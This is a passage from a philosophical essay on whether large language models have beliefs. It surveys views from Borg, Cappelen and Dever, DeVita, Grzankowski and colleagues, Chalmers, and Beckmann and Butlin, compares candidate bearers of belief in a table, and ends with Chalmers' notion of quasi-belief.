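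However, the conclusion that the outputs are meaningless is not a further reason to deny that models have beliefs. It depends on the premise that models lack speakers' intentions and other attitudes, which is most of what is in dispute.

### Are models indifferent to truth?

The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, accepts that models' outputs are meaningful but denies that they are assertions. In her view, models aim at plausibility rather than truth, which is why they mix plausible falsehoods with truths and then make up evidence for both. This resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care what is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

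Cappelen and Dever reply that a model can aim at truth because of its history. Millions of people were trying to say true things when they wrote the training texts, so they are largely true. Training then keeps the weights that match these texts and changes the ones that don't, much as evolution keeps hearts that pump blood.

The comparison with evolution could just as easily support Borg. Pretraining selects for matching the text, so it would favour false answers if the texts were mostly false. Posttraining is a better source for the aim of truth, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, though tests that reward guessing work against it.

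Even if Borg is right, someone who is indifferent to whether what they say is true can still have beliefs. Frankfurt's bullshitter may praise a restaurant he has never been to, but he still believes that he is hungry and that the door is on the left. To show that a model has no beliefs, the sceptic would have to find the same indifference in its internal states and its choices. The probing experiments and the best models' consistent decisions are evidence against such indifference, at least on clear questions.

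### Too many believers?

Cappelen and Dever think the question of belief is much easier than this suggests. They start from what they take to be a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands when we ask it for the capital of France and tells us it is Paris. They argue that anything that understands an English question knows what the words mean, and that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it and therefore believes them. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

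Like Millière and Buckner, they rightly reject the inference that a model only predicts text. They are also right that strange mistakes don't show that a model lacks a mind, since children give irrelevant answers and make things up too.

The first step is the difficulty, because a sceptic will say that we observe a correct sentence after a question, and that "it understood me" is already an interpretation. Cappelen and Dever answer that hundreds of millions of people, over billions of conversations, have judged that ChatGPT understands them. But if people make such judgements very readily, these are not billions of independent pieces of evidence. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), cites a study in which people attributed more agency to a model after as few as three exposures to its outputs. He suggests that the human ability to infer what others think evolved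 for dealing with other humans and goes wrong with chatbots.

DeVita mainly argues against interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make sense of its behaviour. On this view, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the floor. DeVita thinks this describes computational states as if they were the psychological states of living things.

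Interpretationists needn't accept that a simple vacuum cleaner has beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald require that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires give accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. An apple's "desire" to fall doesn't help us predict its fall, because we can only tell that the apple has the desire by watching it fall. We could probably predict a simple vacuum cleaner's movements about as easily from a short description of its program as from what it supposedly wants. We know that a language model multiplies large tables of numbers, but nobody can use this to predict where it will say that Lu's office is.

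DeVita proposes replacing beliefs with neutral "cognitive graphs". For example, when a model answers that it thinks the sky is a shade of blue, it is in a "B-state", in which a query draws on an "information base" to produce an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids the word "belief" but may still attribute too much, since a search engine that scores its results would also fit the description. He also represents the information base as a set of separate items, which looks rather like a discrete store, and researchers who edit models have not clearly found one.

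In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take a position between DeVita's and that of Cappelen and Dever. They treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models as evidence that models have beliefs, but they hold that other evidence can defeat it, as it did for ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot. They examine two common attempts to defeat it.

Some sceptics argue that models lack an ability because they fail at tasks it should make possible, but these failures can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but the network receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. The mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", even though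 they know that it was Noah. Still, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept, a severe enough pattern of errors would be evidence that the ability is missing.

Other sceptics appeal to how models work or how they came about. To them, beliefs seem unnecessary if next-token prediction explains everything a model writes. But brain cells explain what people do without making people's beliefs unnecessary, and predicting the right token after "2 + 2 =" means giving the answer to a sum. Grzankowski and colleagues add that an explanation that would fit any output predicts nothing. They do think this kind of argument works against a model's reports of conscious experience, because the training text is full of such reports, which plausibly explains why a model imitates them.

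They call their view "modest inflationism". On this view, we can attribute undemanding mental states, such as belief, roughly in Fodor's sense, to models that meet the conditions, while remaining cautious about consciousness. This seems sensible, but the hardest part is still to show by experiment whether a particular model meets those conditions.

### If the text voices a character, whose belief is it?

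An actor who plays Macbeth says that he has met witches, and nobody counts this as one of the actor's false beliefs. Similarly, a villain's false claims don't count as beliefs of the model that writes his speech. But the helpful assistant may also be a character, one that posttraining has made the default. If so, it is not obvious what corresponds to the actor, who has beliefs separate from the character's.

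According to Keeling and Street (2026), Jonathan Birch argues that chatbot characters are projections in the user's mind. Several models may contribute to a single conversation, so he sees no lasting entity with a mind that could be the character. Television series support part of his argument, since a dozen writers can keep a character consistent for years even though no such person exists. But the writers' beliefs explain how they do it. If a chatbot is consistent and has no writers, something else has to explain its consistency.

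Those who think there may be a believer disagree about what the believer would be. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not with an abstract model or hardware. Hardware seems a poor candidate because one machine may serve many users and a conversation may move between machines.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare three other candidates. The first is the virtual instance, which is one model's processing of one conversation, connected by attention as it carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other two draw on evidence that a model's activations occupy different regions depending on which persona it presents. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance that stays within one such region. On the model-persona view,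 a mind is everything the model does within that region, across all its conversations.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her museum has moved its clock to the third floor. Later in the conversation, she asks it to play a pirate who is certain that the earth is flat. After that, the company switches the conversation to a newer model, which reads the earlier text and carries on as the assistant. Here is what each candidate might believe:

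| Candidate | What it includes | The clock is on the third floor | The earth is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | All the old model's conversations | Hardly, as only one conversation mentions it | No |
| Conversation thread | This conversation, plausibly even after the switch | Yes | Only if the pirate's lines count as its own |
| Virtual instance | This conversation until the switch | Yes, until the switch | Only if the pirate's lines count as its own |
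| Instance-persona | One character's part of this conversation, on one model | The assistant does | The pirate might |
| Model-persona | One character in all the old model's conversations | The assistant does in this conversation only | The pirate might |

Each candidate has awkward consequences. The model behaves so differently in different conversations that Chalmers, among others, has rejected it as a candidate. The virtual instance and the instance-persona last only as long as a stretch of activity, although the machinery that produced them remains. The model-persona lasts longer, but nothing that happens to it in one conversation affects it in another, so only similarity links it across conversations. *This Is So Claude!*, a 2026 paper on how people recognise an AI character, notes that Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary and don't claim to have settled the question.

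Different beliefs may have different holders. The belief that the clock has moved belongs most naturally to the conversation, because nothing outside the conversation depends on it. The belief that Paris is the capital of France fits the model or the model-persona better, since the same weights produce that answer every time. Researchers who combine an assistant's answers from thousands of separate conversations are in effect studying the model or the model-persona.

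The pirate may not believe anything, even if he is a separate candidate for having beliefs. An interpreter could test this by asking him to plan a voyage. If he warns the crew about the edge of the world but plots a course that would work only on a globe, he is reciting the claim that the earth is flat without using it to plan. If the claim shapes his route, his supplies and his advice to other captains, there is a stronger case that he believes it.

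### Quasi-belief

Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss these questions without first deciding what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief if interpreting it as having the belief makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Interpretationists already count this as belief. Others can agree that a model has quasi-beliefs and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

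DeVita objects that the explanations this gives are psychological in name only, and that it could lead researchers to overlook states in a model that are quite unlike human ones. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers could accept both points, since he doesn't offer the term "quasi-belief" as an account of what goes on inside a model or as a reason to stop asking about real belief.

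Quasi-belief requires behaviour that we can interpret, but it doesn't require a discrete store or any other particular internal structure, and attributing it to a system leaves open whether the system is conscious. The museum's chatbot C, which named a different floor every time, has no quasi-belief about where the clock is. We would also still have to decide whether quasi-beliefs belong to the model, the conversation or the character. Talking about quasi-belief therefore lets us postpone the dispute over representation, but we still need something like the principle of charity to work out what a system quasi-believes, and the system's errors and contradictions still make this difficult.
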